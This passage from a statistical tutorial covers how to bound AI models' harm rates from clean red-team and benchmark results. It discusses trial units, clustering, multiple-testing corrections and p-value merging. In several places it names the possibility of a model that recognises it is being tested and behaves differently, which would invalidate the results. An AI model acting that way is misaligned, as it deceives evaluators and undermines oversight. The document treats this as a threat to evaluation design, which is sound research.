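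If all the attempts might succeed or fail together, a million failures give the same upper bound on the model's success rate as a single failure, 95%. The developer could not rule out a success rate of 90%, because a model with that rate might fail every attempt in one out of ten repetitions of the test.

The counts cannot exclude such extreme dependence, though few people would believe in it, so the developer has to exclude it through the design of the test. Suppose five red teams worked separately, each with its own judge and tools, and the developer could defend only independence between teams. Five clean records would then give a bound of 45%, and ten such teams would give 26%. To reach 5.8%, the developer must defend independence between all 50 campaigns.

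### The trial unit in published results

A trial unit is whatever a tester counts as one independent test. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. This suggests that the unit is the prompt, or perhaps the response. Counting by prompt and counting by response can give different failure rates on the same data.

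Kaur shows this with the model card (the document of test results published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and four drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses, and the card omits the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

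Kaur argues that an adaptive red-teaming campaign has to count as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt is shaped by the last. An independent repetition has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse these formulas in its own favour is to count each attempt separately.

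One campaign can provide far more evidence than one prompt, so counting 50 campaigns instead of 1,000 attempts doesn't necessarily discard most of the evidence. Kaur measures the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as probable if the model is safe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

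A failed campaign is much weaker evidence of safety if the campaign also works on safe models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, one failure is only 1.5 times as probable for a safe model, and five failures together provide less evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a published procedure. To measure them, a red team needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A high success rate on the control may still mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it suspects a test.

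Likelihood ratios multiply across campaigns only if the campaigns are independent. If there is a 1% chance that a shared fault would make all 50 campaigns find nothing in any model, a clean record is at most 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that infers it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout. All the results then depend on that one strategy, which limits the total evidence they can provide.

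### How much a clean benchmark can show

For a fixed benchmark, Kaur compares a harm rate of p with a rate half as high. The clean result is more probable at the lower rate, by a factor of

[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]^n.

On AdvBench's 520 prompts, this factor is about 14 when p is 1%, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should favour the lower one by 14 to 1 after a clean result. The factor is only 1.3 when p is 0.1%, and 1.03 when p is 0.01%. A clean result is weak evidence for the lower rate when harm is so rare that the tester would not have expected to see any.

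| Harm rate p | Clean prompts needed to favour p/2 over p by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

Kaur derives a harm rate below which no feasible benchmark certifies anything. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts and requires only that zero failures double the odds of the lower of the two rates being compared, this limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm falls below it, since the true rates are mostly unknown. The calculation also assumes roughly independent prompts. If clustering produced a design effect of 4.8, the 100,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 21,000 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 6.7 in 100,000.

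Kaur uses the same method to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so even one is fewer than expected. Kaur acknowledges that a single harmful answer counts against the model only when the higher of the two harm rates being compared is below about 0.27%.

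*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) derives exact tests, and their power, for when k successes in n trials, with k zero or small, allow a tester to conclude that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. In a sequential version, the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply these tools to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support the policy claims attached to them.

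Their test assumes that the n trials are independent. With a threshold of 1%, 299 trials without a failure are enough to pass. The developer's 1,000 attempts would pass easily if each counted as a trial, but its 50 campaigns would be too few. The evaluations that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticise are probably weaker still if their trials came in positively correlated groups, since each group would count as fewer independent trials than it contains.

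### Doubt about independence

So far, the developer has assumed either independence or a specific form of dependence. An assessor may instead think the tests are probably independent without being sure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) works out how this doubt affects confidence in safety-critical software, with examples from nuclear reactor protection and autonomous vehicles.

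In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it on the test results. Confidence here means a degree of belief in a claim about this particular system, unlike the 95% in a confidence bound. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements, such as being 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements gives after the tests.

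Salako and Zhao use a simple model of correlation with two unknowns: the probability that any given test fails, and the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If a failure always follows a failure, every test in the series has the same result as the first. The assessor also adds to the prior the probability that the tests are positively correlated.

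One of the paper's examples requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the assessor starts out 75% sure that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The following figures come from the paper's formula, with an invented 5% prior probability that the test results are positively correlated.

| Tests without failure | Confidence if the assessor is sure of independence | Confidence with 5% belief in positive correlation |
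|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

With the doubt included, successful tests at first raise confidence and later reduce it. In the worst case, the 5% is the probability of a system that just misses the requirement and whose tests either all pass or all fail. That system has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. A good system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and independent tests has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 in a row. After that many successes, the bad system is the more likely explanation.

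Allowing for correlation between tests can greatly raise the upper bound on the probability of failure. After 100,000 tests without failure, Salako and Zhao obtain a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if they assume independence. In their example, assigning a prior probability of less than half a percent to positive correlation raises the bound to 10%. Belief in negative correlation makes almost no difference when there are no failures.

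This decline is partly due to the method's deliberately pessimistic prior, under which a good system fails at a rate of exactly one in 100,000 tests, the highest rate consistent with the assessor's statement. If the assessor were instead 75% confident that the system had no faults at all, confidence in the table's last column would keep rising, towards 94%. Salako and Zhao consider that belief reasonable for some simple reactor protection software, but not for autonomous vehicles, which rely on imperfect machine learning. It would be at least as hard to defend for a large language model.

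A few failures can help because they rule out perfect correlation. If the results were perfectly correlated, the system would have failed every test or none. Confidence can then approach certainty as successes accumulate, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required.

Salako and Zhao's pessimistic explanations for a clean record include tests that are too easy, a generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails, and a checker that misses failures. An AI developer can look for these problems without waiting for its own model to fail. If its red team ran the same campaigns against a positive control and the judge recorded successes, these explanations would become much less plausible. Another 1,000 failed attempts on the original model could not provide this evidence, because the same flaw could affect every attempt.

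### What an evaluator needs to report

A reader cannot choose between the bounds of 0.30% and 5.8% without knowing how the developer ran its tests. Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results that includes the trial unit, the exact number of trials and harmful results in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, and the intra-cluster correlation or an upper limit on it. It also includes two bounds, the exact bound on the nominal count and a bound from a method that models the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is how the developer obtained 1.4%. The template also requires the procedure's success rate on a positive control.

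Comparisons between models also need to account for clustering. Anthropic says that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of evaluations. If both models answered the same clustered questions, Miller recommends reporting the difference between their scores with a standard error calculated from the question-by-question differences and adjusted for clustering.

The evaluator already has most of this information when the test ends. If the test found no failures, however, the evaluator must get the correlation from other data. Kaur reviewed nine developer disclosures dated from 2023 to May 2025, including reports on GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and none reported its dependence structure. The review does not show whether reporting has improved since then.

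## Error rates for many tests and the dependence they tolerate

The developer's 20 safety metrics produce 20 p-values, one for each unsafe null. The rule for combining them depends on whether the developer wants to certify that the model is safe on all 20 metrics, certify particular metrics, or find out whether the model is unsafe on at least one. Some of these rules lose their guarantee when the tests are dependent.

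All the rules assume that each p-value is valid by itself. If a null hypothesis is true, its p-value must be 5% or less at most 5% of the time, and the same must hold for every other level. Clustered prompts, or a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, can make a single p-value invalid, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix this. Arbitrary dependence means only that individually valid p-values may vary together in any way.

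### Certifying all 20 metrics

To claim that the model is safe on every metric, the developer tests each of the 20 metrics at the ordinary 5% level and certifies the model only if every test rejects the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe on that metric. This is called an intersection-union test because the overall null hypothesis is a union (the model is unsafe on at least one metric) and the claim is an intersection (it is safe on all of them). The test needs no correction for the number of metrics, whatever the dependence between their results.

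The proof is short. If the claim is false, the model is unsafe on at least one metric, say metric 7. A false certification requires all 20 tests to reject, including the test of metric 7, so

P(all 20 tests reject) ≤ P(test 7 rejects) ≤ 0.05.

The proof doesn't depend on how the other 19 tests relate to metric 7 or to one another, because those tests can only make a false certification less likely.

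In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), Berger proposed the test for products that must meet several standards at once. One example is upholstery fabric, which had nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Berger points out that a realistic joint model of the nine measurements would be very difficult to build, while testing each one is easy. Safety metrics that share prompts and judges are also very difficult to model jointly but easy to test individually.

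Berger also shows that under mild conditions the 5% limit is exact. The worst case is a model that just fails one threshold and is very good on every other metric, because it then almost always passes the other 19 tests. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves the same result for tests of whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body. In other cases the chance of wrongly certifying a model is much lower than 5%. For example, a model that just fails two thresholds has only a 0.25% chance of certification if those two tests are independent.

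This strictness makes it hard for safe models to pass. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for releasing product changes. A change must not worsen any of several guardrail metrics by more than a set margin. If ten independent guardrail tests each have 80% power, a harmless change passes them all less than 11% of the time. With 20 such tests, the figure is 1.2%.

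The developer would fare far worse with the 500-request test, which a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% passes only 44% of the time. If the model had that rate on all 20 metrics and the tests were independent, its chance of passing them all would be less than one in ten million. Positive dependence raises that chance, which would reach 44% if the 20 tests always gave the same result.

Schultzberg and colleagues recommend keeping α unchanged and dividing β, the probability of a type II error, by the number of tests. For 80% power overall, each of the 20 tests needs a β of 20%/20 = 1%, or 99% power. The chance that at least one test fails a safe model is then at most 20 × 1% = 20%, however the tests depend on one another. To distinguish a true rate of 1% from the 2% limit, a test needs roughly 1,000 requests for 80% power and 2,300 for 99% power.

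Raising the significance level of each test takes fewer resources, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions it as a way to offset the low power. In a safety case, it would weaken the guarantee, because with each test at the 10% level, a model in Berger's worst case has a 10% chance of certification.

The developer must also choose the metrics before seeing the results. If it tries five independent versions of an unsafe metric and keeps whichever one passes, the chance of a pass rises from 5% to 23%.

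### Certifying particular metrics

A developer that cannot certify all 20 metrics may still want to certify some of them. Suppose every score is on the safe side of its threshold, but by margins that vary, and the p-values from smallest to largest are

0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0021, 0.0028, 0.0032, 0.0033, 0.009, 0.012, 0.016, 0.019, 0.024, 0.028, 0.041, 0.046, 0.055, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.21.

Six of the 20 p-values exceed 0.05, so the tests don't support the claim that all 20 metrics are safe. The other 14 metrics would each pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. But if the model were exactly at the limit on all 20 metrics, and so unsafe on all of them, 20 independent tests at this level would produce at least one false certificate 64% of the time.

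A safety case usually presents a list of certified metrics and relies on the whole list, which is wrong if any entry is wrong. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection, which here means at least one false certificate in the list. Some statisticians would not correct for multiple tests. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a researcher who tests several null hypotheses, and draws a separate conclusion about each, has only one chance of error per conclusion. This is right for a reader who cares about a single metric and chose it in advance.

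The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction. With 20 tests and a target of 5%, the developer certifies only metrics whose p-values are at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The proof uses the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If k of the 20 metrics are unsafe, then

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ k × 0.0025 ≤ 0.05.

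The union bound, and therefore the guarantee, holds under any dependence, because overlap between events only makes the probability that at least one occurs smaller than the sum of their probabilities. But the correction can be much stricter than necessary. If all 20 metrics are exactly at their limits, the true FWER is 1 − 0.9975^20, or 4.9%, when the tests are independent, and 0.25% when they are identical.

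The table shows what happens between these extremes for normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between tests | True FWER with Bonferroni | Cut-off that would give an FWER of exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.41% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 5% |

*Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) derives the same two extremes, the full Bonferroni correction at zero correlation and no correction as the correlation approaches 1. Moderate correlation helps the developer little. At a correlation of 0.5, the necessary cut-off is still below 0.5%, a tenth of the uncorrected 5%.

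A developer that knows nothing about the dependence cannot relax the cut-off, because two false certificates might never occur together, in which case the union bound would be exact and the FWER would be the full 5%.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and certifies at least as many metrics. The developer compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, Bonferroni certifies three metrics. Holm also certifies the fourth, whose p-value of 0.0028 is below 0.05/17 = 0.0029, and stops at the fifth.

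The cut-off can rise without raising the chance of a false certificate above 5%. Suppose again that k metrics are unsafe. Before the developer first certifies an unsafe metric, it can have certified at most the 20 − k safe ones, so the cut-off at that step is at most 0.05/k. A false certificate requires at least one of the k unsafe metrics to have a p-value that small. By the union bound, which holds under any dependence, the probability of this is at most k × 0.05/k = 5%.

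Holm's procedure still loses power when tests duplicate one another. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the example of a list in which two methods are really the same. Including both adds no information but makes the cut-off stricter for everything else.

### Procedures that rely on positive dependence

Several procedures certify more metrics than Holm's but guarantee their error rates only under some kinds of dependence. They derive from R. J. Simes's 1986 test of the global null, the hypothesis that all 20 nulls are true. Simes's test rejects the global null if, for at least one i from 1 to 20, the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/20. Unlike a Bonferroni test, which uses only the smallest p-value, it can also reject because many p-values are moderately small.

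Rejecting the global null does not show which of the 20 nulls is false. Hochberg's procedure adapts Simes's test to individual metrics. It uses Holm's cut-offs but starts from the largest p-value and works down. At the first p-value below its cut-off, the developer certifies that metric and every metric with a smaller p-value. In the example, the sixth-smallest p-value, 0.0033, is just below 0.05/15, so Hochberg's procedure certifies six metrics. Holm's procedure stops at the fifth, so it never reaches the sixth. Hochberg's procedure controls the FWER whenever Simes's test is valid for the true nulls.

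Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The FDR is the expected value of the false discovery proportion, which is the share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when nothing is rejected. Their procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/20, and rejects the i nulls with the smallest p-values. In the example, the twelfth smallest p-value, 0.028, is below 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, and no larger p-value meets its cut-off, so the developer certifies 12 metrics.

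The FDR equals the FWER if every null is true, since any rejection then makes the false discovery proportion 100%. Otherwise the FDR can be much lower. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit on four metrics and so clearly safe on the other 16 that their p-values are close to zero. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure issues at least one false certificate about 16% of the time, but its FDR is only 1% because the 16 correct certificates keep the proportion of false ones small.

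Benjamini and Hochberg say that controlling the FWER is important when one wrong inference is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. This is often true of a safety case, because a false certificate for help with biological weapons does just as much harm when 16 other certificates are true. The FDR is more suitable for screening. A developer might use it to choose which of several hundred behaviours to study further, since a few false leads would only waste some effort.

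Both Simes's test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keep their guarantees when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that they also do so under positive regression dependence (PRDS). To define it, call a set D of possible lists of p-values increasing if raising any p-value in a list that belongs to D gives another list in D. One increasing set contains every list whose p-values are all above 5%. The p-values are PRDS if, for every true null i and every increasing set D, the probability

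P(the list of p-values is in D | the i-th p-value is x)

never falls as x rises. In other words, learning that an unsafe metric had a higher p-value must never make high p-values elsewhere less likely.

One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if the statistic for each true null has a correlation of zero or more with every other statistic. The developer's metrics might meet it if their only shared source of variation were a judge whose leniency varied between test runs, and greater leniency lowered the measured rate of harm on every metric. The condition allows negative correlations among the metrics that really are safe.

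Negatively correlated metrics, such as the rates of harmful answers and flat refusals in the same outputs, can violate the PRDS condition. If the developer sets an upper limit on both rates, a low p-value for harm tends to go with a high p-value for refusals. Positive correlation does not always satisfy the condition either. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that two variables can be positively associated, which is a weaker form of positive dependence, without being PRDS.

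A case with two p-values shows how the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee can fail. With two tests, the procedure rejects a null whose p-value is at most 2.5%, and rejects both nulls if both p-values are at most 5%. Suppose both nulls are true and the p-values vary together as follows:

- Whenever one p-value is below 2.5%, the other is above 97.5%.
- Whenever one p-value is between 2.5% and 5%, so is the other.

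The procedure makes a false rejection when the first p-value is below 2.5%, when the second is below 2.5%, or when both are between 2.5% and 5%. Each of these events has a probability of 2.5%, and no two can happen together, so the FDR is 7.5%. *The False Discovery Rate (FDR) of Multiple Tests* (2015) proves that no dependence between two p-values can raise the FDR above 7.5%.

For m tests, the worst case multiplies the error rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This factor is 1.5 for two tests, 3.6 for 20 and 7.5 for 1,000. For 20 tests, the proof that it cannot be higher divides p-values from 0 to 5% into 20 equal bands. A p-value in the k-th band is above (k − 1) × 0.05/20, so the procedure can reject a true null in that band only if it rejects at least k nulls in total. That null then adds at most 1/k to the false discovery proportion. Its p-value has a 0.0025 probability of falling in each band,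 so one true null adds at most 0.0025 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) to the FDR. Twenty true nulls together add at most 0.05 × 3.6, or 18%.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure therefore divides every cut-off by this factor, which restores the 5% limit on the FDR under arbitrary dependence. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2021) avoids the correction by applying a similar procedure, e-BH, to e-values instead of p-values.

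The table shows each procedure applied to the example. In the second column, i is the rank of a p-value, counting from the smallest.

| Procedure | Cut-off for the i-th smallest p-value | Metrics certified |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 14 |
| Bonferroni | 0.05/20 | 3 |
| Holm (from the smallest up) | 0.05/(21 − i) | 4 |
| Hochberg (from the largest down) | 0.05/(21 − i) | 6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.05 × i/20 | 12 |
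| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.05 × i/(20 × 3.6) | 6 |

The choice of procedure can change an important conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. Bonferroni and Hochberg's procedure both found three significant differences between the treatments. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also found significantly lower mortality with one treatment, because the p-value of 0.0095 was below its cut-off of 0.013. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for 15 tests would lower that cut-off to 0.004, and the mortality difference would no longer be significant.

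In practice the worst case is probably rare. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the distribution that produces it as "quite bizarre", and report that two negatively correlated normal statistics exceed the stated error rate only very slightly at conventional levels. Zheng, Li and colleagues say in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) that the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is often too conservative and loses much power. But a developer that uses Hochberg's procedure has to argue for PRDS in its safety case, while Holm's procedure requires no assumption about dependence. In the example, using Holm's procedure instead of Hochberg's means two fewer certificates. For a short list of metrics where every certificate matters, Holm's procedure still seems the better default.

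### When false certificates come together

An FDR of 5% is compatible with very different patterns of error. Suppose all 20 nulls are true and the 20 p-values are always identical. When the shared p-value is at most 5%, which happens 5% of the time, it meets the cut-off for i = 20 and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure certifies every metric. Otherwise it certifies none. The FDR is exactly 5%, so the guarantee holds, but when errors occur, there are always 20 false certificates at once.

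With independent tests, the procedure would also make a mistake 5% of the time, but when it did, it would usually issue only one false certificate. A reader who saw 20 certificates could reasonably conclude that they were not all errors, whereas 20 certificates from identical tests are no more evidence than one.

At a fixed cut-off, dependence between the tests changes the variance of the number of false certificates but not the expected number. With the Bonferroni cut-off and 20 true nulls, the expected number is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. The variance is also about 0.05 if the tests are independent, but about 1 if they are identical. Dependence multiplies the variance by the same design effect that applies to clustered attempts, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests and ρ is now the correlation between false rejections in any two tests.

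A stricter cut-off makes these bursts rarer, but the errors still come in groups. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.9 between test statistics, the Bonferroni cut-off produces at least one false certificate in only 1.1% of repetitions, and those repetitions average 4.7 false certificates each.

Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, shows that dependence between tests greatly affects the variance of the number of false discoveries, and that the formula for independent tests is inadequate. Dependence can also affect the variance of the false discovery proportion. Mei and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests*, study large numbers of weakly dependent tests. As the number of tests grows, the proportion converges to the same value as under independence, but its variance for a finite number of tests can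 be very different. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (2022) gives conditions under which dependence increases the variance for normal test statistics, and also finds an increase in simulations that violate those conditions.

In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the group labels in real measurements of DNA, gene activity and metabolites, so that every null hypothesis was true, and then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For metabolites, with about 65 measurements per dataset, the procedure found no differences in about 96% of 10,000 shuffled datasets, but in some of the others it reported as many as 85% of the measurements as real differences.

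The metabolite data involve few, strongly correlated tests, so they resemble the developer's metrics more closely than the genetic data do. The error rate was under control, but the few datasets that produced errors would have looked like overwhelming evidence. The researchers warn that small biases in the data, or publishing only positive results, can make such datasets more common than a 5% error rate implies. A developer that reruns its tests after every round of training and publishes the best set of results would run the same risk.

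Kanduri and colleagues also compared other corrections, using about 60 simulated datasets on which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had reported many false findings and 100 on which it had not. Bonferroni and Holm consistently produced few false findings but found the fewest real effects. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure was in between on both measures. Among papers on DNA methylation that named one of three corrections, fewer than 2% used Benjamini-Yekutieli, compared with about 57% for Bonferroni and 31% for Benjamini-Hochberg.

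One alternative is to control the false discovery proportion itself instead of its average. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is possible under any dependence if the researcher knows the distribution of the true nulls' test statistics in the actual dataset. If a common cause has pushed all those statistics towards significance, that distribution has shifted, and the cut-off shifts with it. In practice the researcher has to estimate the distribution. Their method for doing so needs at least three measurements for each hypothesis, and its guarantee holds only as the number of hypotheses grows. The method is designed for hundreds or thousands of tests, so twenty metrics are probably too few to estimate the distribution from.

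### Combining p-values into one

To show that at least one metric is unsafe, the developer reverses the direction of the tests. It starts from 20 safe nulls and tests the global null that the model is safe on every metric. Rejecting the global null raises an alarm. If the developer raised the alarm whenever any of 20 independent tests was significant at 5%, a model exactly at all 20 limits would trigger it 64% of the time. An alert rule that responds to any one of five monitors has the same problem on a smaller scale. The developer can use the Bonferroni cut-off under any dependence, or Simes's test if it can justify assuming PRDS. Failing to reject the global null with either test does not show that the model is safe, because safety is the null hypothesis.

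Another option is to merge the 20 p-values into a single p-value for the global null. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* that many procedures for controlling the FWER also rely on a test of the global null. Merging p-values for different unsafe nulls would not help certify a model, since a rejection would show only that the model is safe on at least one metric. But merging is useful when several p-values concern the same unsafe null.

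Suppose five judges score the same 500 answers on one metric. After allowing for each judge's errors, the developer obtains p-values of 0.011, 0.013, 0.016, 0.022 and 0.058 for the same null hypothesis. The p-values are strongly dependent because the judges scored the same answers, but the developer doesn't know the form of the dependence.

The average of the five is 0.024. The average of several p-values is not itself a valid p-value, but twice the average is valid under any dependence. To prove this for a level α, give each p-value p a score of

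2 − 2p/α, or zero if that is negative.

If the null is true, the expected score is at most α, the area of a triangle with height 2 and base α. The expected average of the five scores is also at most α, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms vary together. When the average p-value is α/2 or less, the average score is at least 1. Since the scores are nonnegative, Markov's inequality implies that this happens with a probability of at most α.

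The harmonic mean of the p-values is their number divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so it gives more weight to the smallest ones. Many analysts use it directly as a p-value, but this is an approximation that rejects slightly too often even when the tests are independent. Under arbitrary dependence, the harmonic mean is a valid p-value only if multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of tests, from about 3.6 for five tests to about 5.5 for 20.

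The Cauchy combination calculates T, the average of tan(π(0.5 − p)) over all the p-values, and converts it to a combined p-value with the formula 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. If each p-value is uniform under the null, the combined p-value is exact when the tests are independent or identical, because T follows the same Cauchy distribution in both cases. For normal test statistics with correlations in between, it is an approximation that improves as the significance level gets smaller. The method has no guarantee under arbitrary dependence. When the p-values are small, the combined p-value nearly equals their harmonic mean, because tan(π(0.5 − p)) is then close to 1/(πp).

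| Method | Merged p-value for the five judges | Guarantee under arbitrary dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p-value | 0.058 | Exact |
| Bonferroni (five times the smallest) | 0.055 | Exact |
| Twice the mean | 0.048 | Exact |
| Harmonic mean times 3.6 | 0.061 | Exact |
| Harmonic mean | 0.017 | None; approximate |
| Cauchy combination | 0.017 | None; approximate |

Of the four exact methods, only twice the mean certifies the metric at the 5% level. The order would be different with other p-values. Bonferroni does best when one p-value is very small, while taking the largest p-value does best when all five are just under 0.05. The developer therefore has to choose a method before seeing the results, because picking the smallest merged p-value afterwards would be another uncorrected selection.

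The approximate methods give a p-value about a third as large as the exact ones. Part of that gap arises because the exact methods also protect against kinds of dependence that five judges are unlikely to show. But a developer that reports 0.017 is making an assumption about the dependence between the judges, and a safety case should state it.

### Learning the dependence from the data

Resampling methods estimate the dependence between tests instead of assuming the worst case. The best known is Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 procedure. It suits a developer that wants to show a new model is safer than its predecessor on each of 20 metrics, when both models answered the same prompts and all the metrics use the same answers.

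If the two models behaved identically, it would make no difference which model's name was attached to which answer. The developer can therefore simulate the null as follows:

1. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' answers, and move all 20 scores for each answer together.
2. Recalculate the 20 p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and use the 5th percentile of the smallest p-values as the cut-off for the real data.

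Moving the 20 scores together preserves the correlations between metrics, so the developer doesn't need to know them in advance. If the metrics are duplicates, the 20 p-values are equal in every round and the cut-off is 5%. If the metrics are independent, the cut-off is about 0.26%, almost the same as Bonferroni. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 1.5%, six times the Bonferroni cut-off.

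The guarantee requires the units that the developer swaps to be independent. If prompts come in clusters, the developer has to swap whole clusters, and for red-team attempts it has to swap whole campaigns. The swaps simulate the case where the models do not differ on any metric. If the models differ on some metrics, the FWER guarantee also requires the p-values of the true nulls to have the same joint distribution whether or not the other nulls are true.

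Swapping cannot test a fixed limit, such as a harmful-answer rate below 2%, because there is no second model to swap with. The developer could instead use the bootstrap, drawing prompts at random from its own data, keeping each prompt's 20 scores together, and measuring how the 20 rates vary together. This is an approximation, and it works poorly for rare failures. When a metric has only two or three harmful answers, the developer can learn little about how its errors correlate with those of other metrics, and nothing when it has none.

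Computing time can also be an obstacle. Kanduri and colleagues tested a resampling method on only about 160 of their 10,000 simulated datasets because they wanted at least 1,000 permutations for each. They report that geneticists still increasingly regard permutation as the gold standard for whole-genome scans, where neighbouring sites are strongly correlated. A developer with 20 metrics and a few thousand stored scores could do the calculation in seconds, because the model doesn't have to be run again.

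Resampling can only reveal dependence that varies within the data. If one judge was too lenient throughout, or the model treated every session as a possible test, every resampled dataset would contain the same bias, and the cut-off would not change.

The following table compares the procedures for 20 tests at a nominal level of 5%.

| Procedure | Guarantee | Dependence tolerated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
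| Intersection-union test | At most a 5% chance of falsely certifying all 20 metrics | Any | Each test needs about 99% power for 80% overall |
| Bonferroni | FWER of at most 5% | Any | Cut-off of 0.25%, far too strict if tests are nearly identical |
| Holm | FWER of at most 5% | Any | Slightly less strict than Bonferroni, but still ignores correlation |
| Simes | At most a 5% chance of falsely rejecting the global null | Independence or PRDS; up to 18% otherwise | Doesn't identify which null is false |
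| Hochberg | FWER of at most 5% | Independence or PRDS | Requires an argument for PRDS |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | FDR of at most 5% | Independence or PRDS; up to 18% otherwise | Allows some false certificates, which may come all at once |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | FDR of at most 5% | Any | Cut-offs 3.6 times as strict as Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Twice the mean | A valid p-value for one shared null | Any | A few large p-values can prevent rejection |
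| Harmonic mean or Cauchy combination | An approximate p-value for one shared null | Many common kinds, with no guarantee for arbitrary dependence | The harmonic mean needs a factor of 5.5 to be valid in the worst case |
| Westfall-Young | FWER of at most 5%, approximate with the bootstrap | Any that resampling reproduces | Needs independent units to resample and enough failures |

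## E-values and what they guarantee under dependence

Correcting for arbitrary dependence reduced the developer's Benjamini-Hochberg certificates from 12 to six. E-values do not need this correction. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null, as small p-values are.

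An e-value can be read as the return on a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the bet makes no profit on average and a return of 20 units would be surprising.

### Building an e-value

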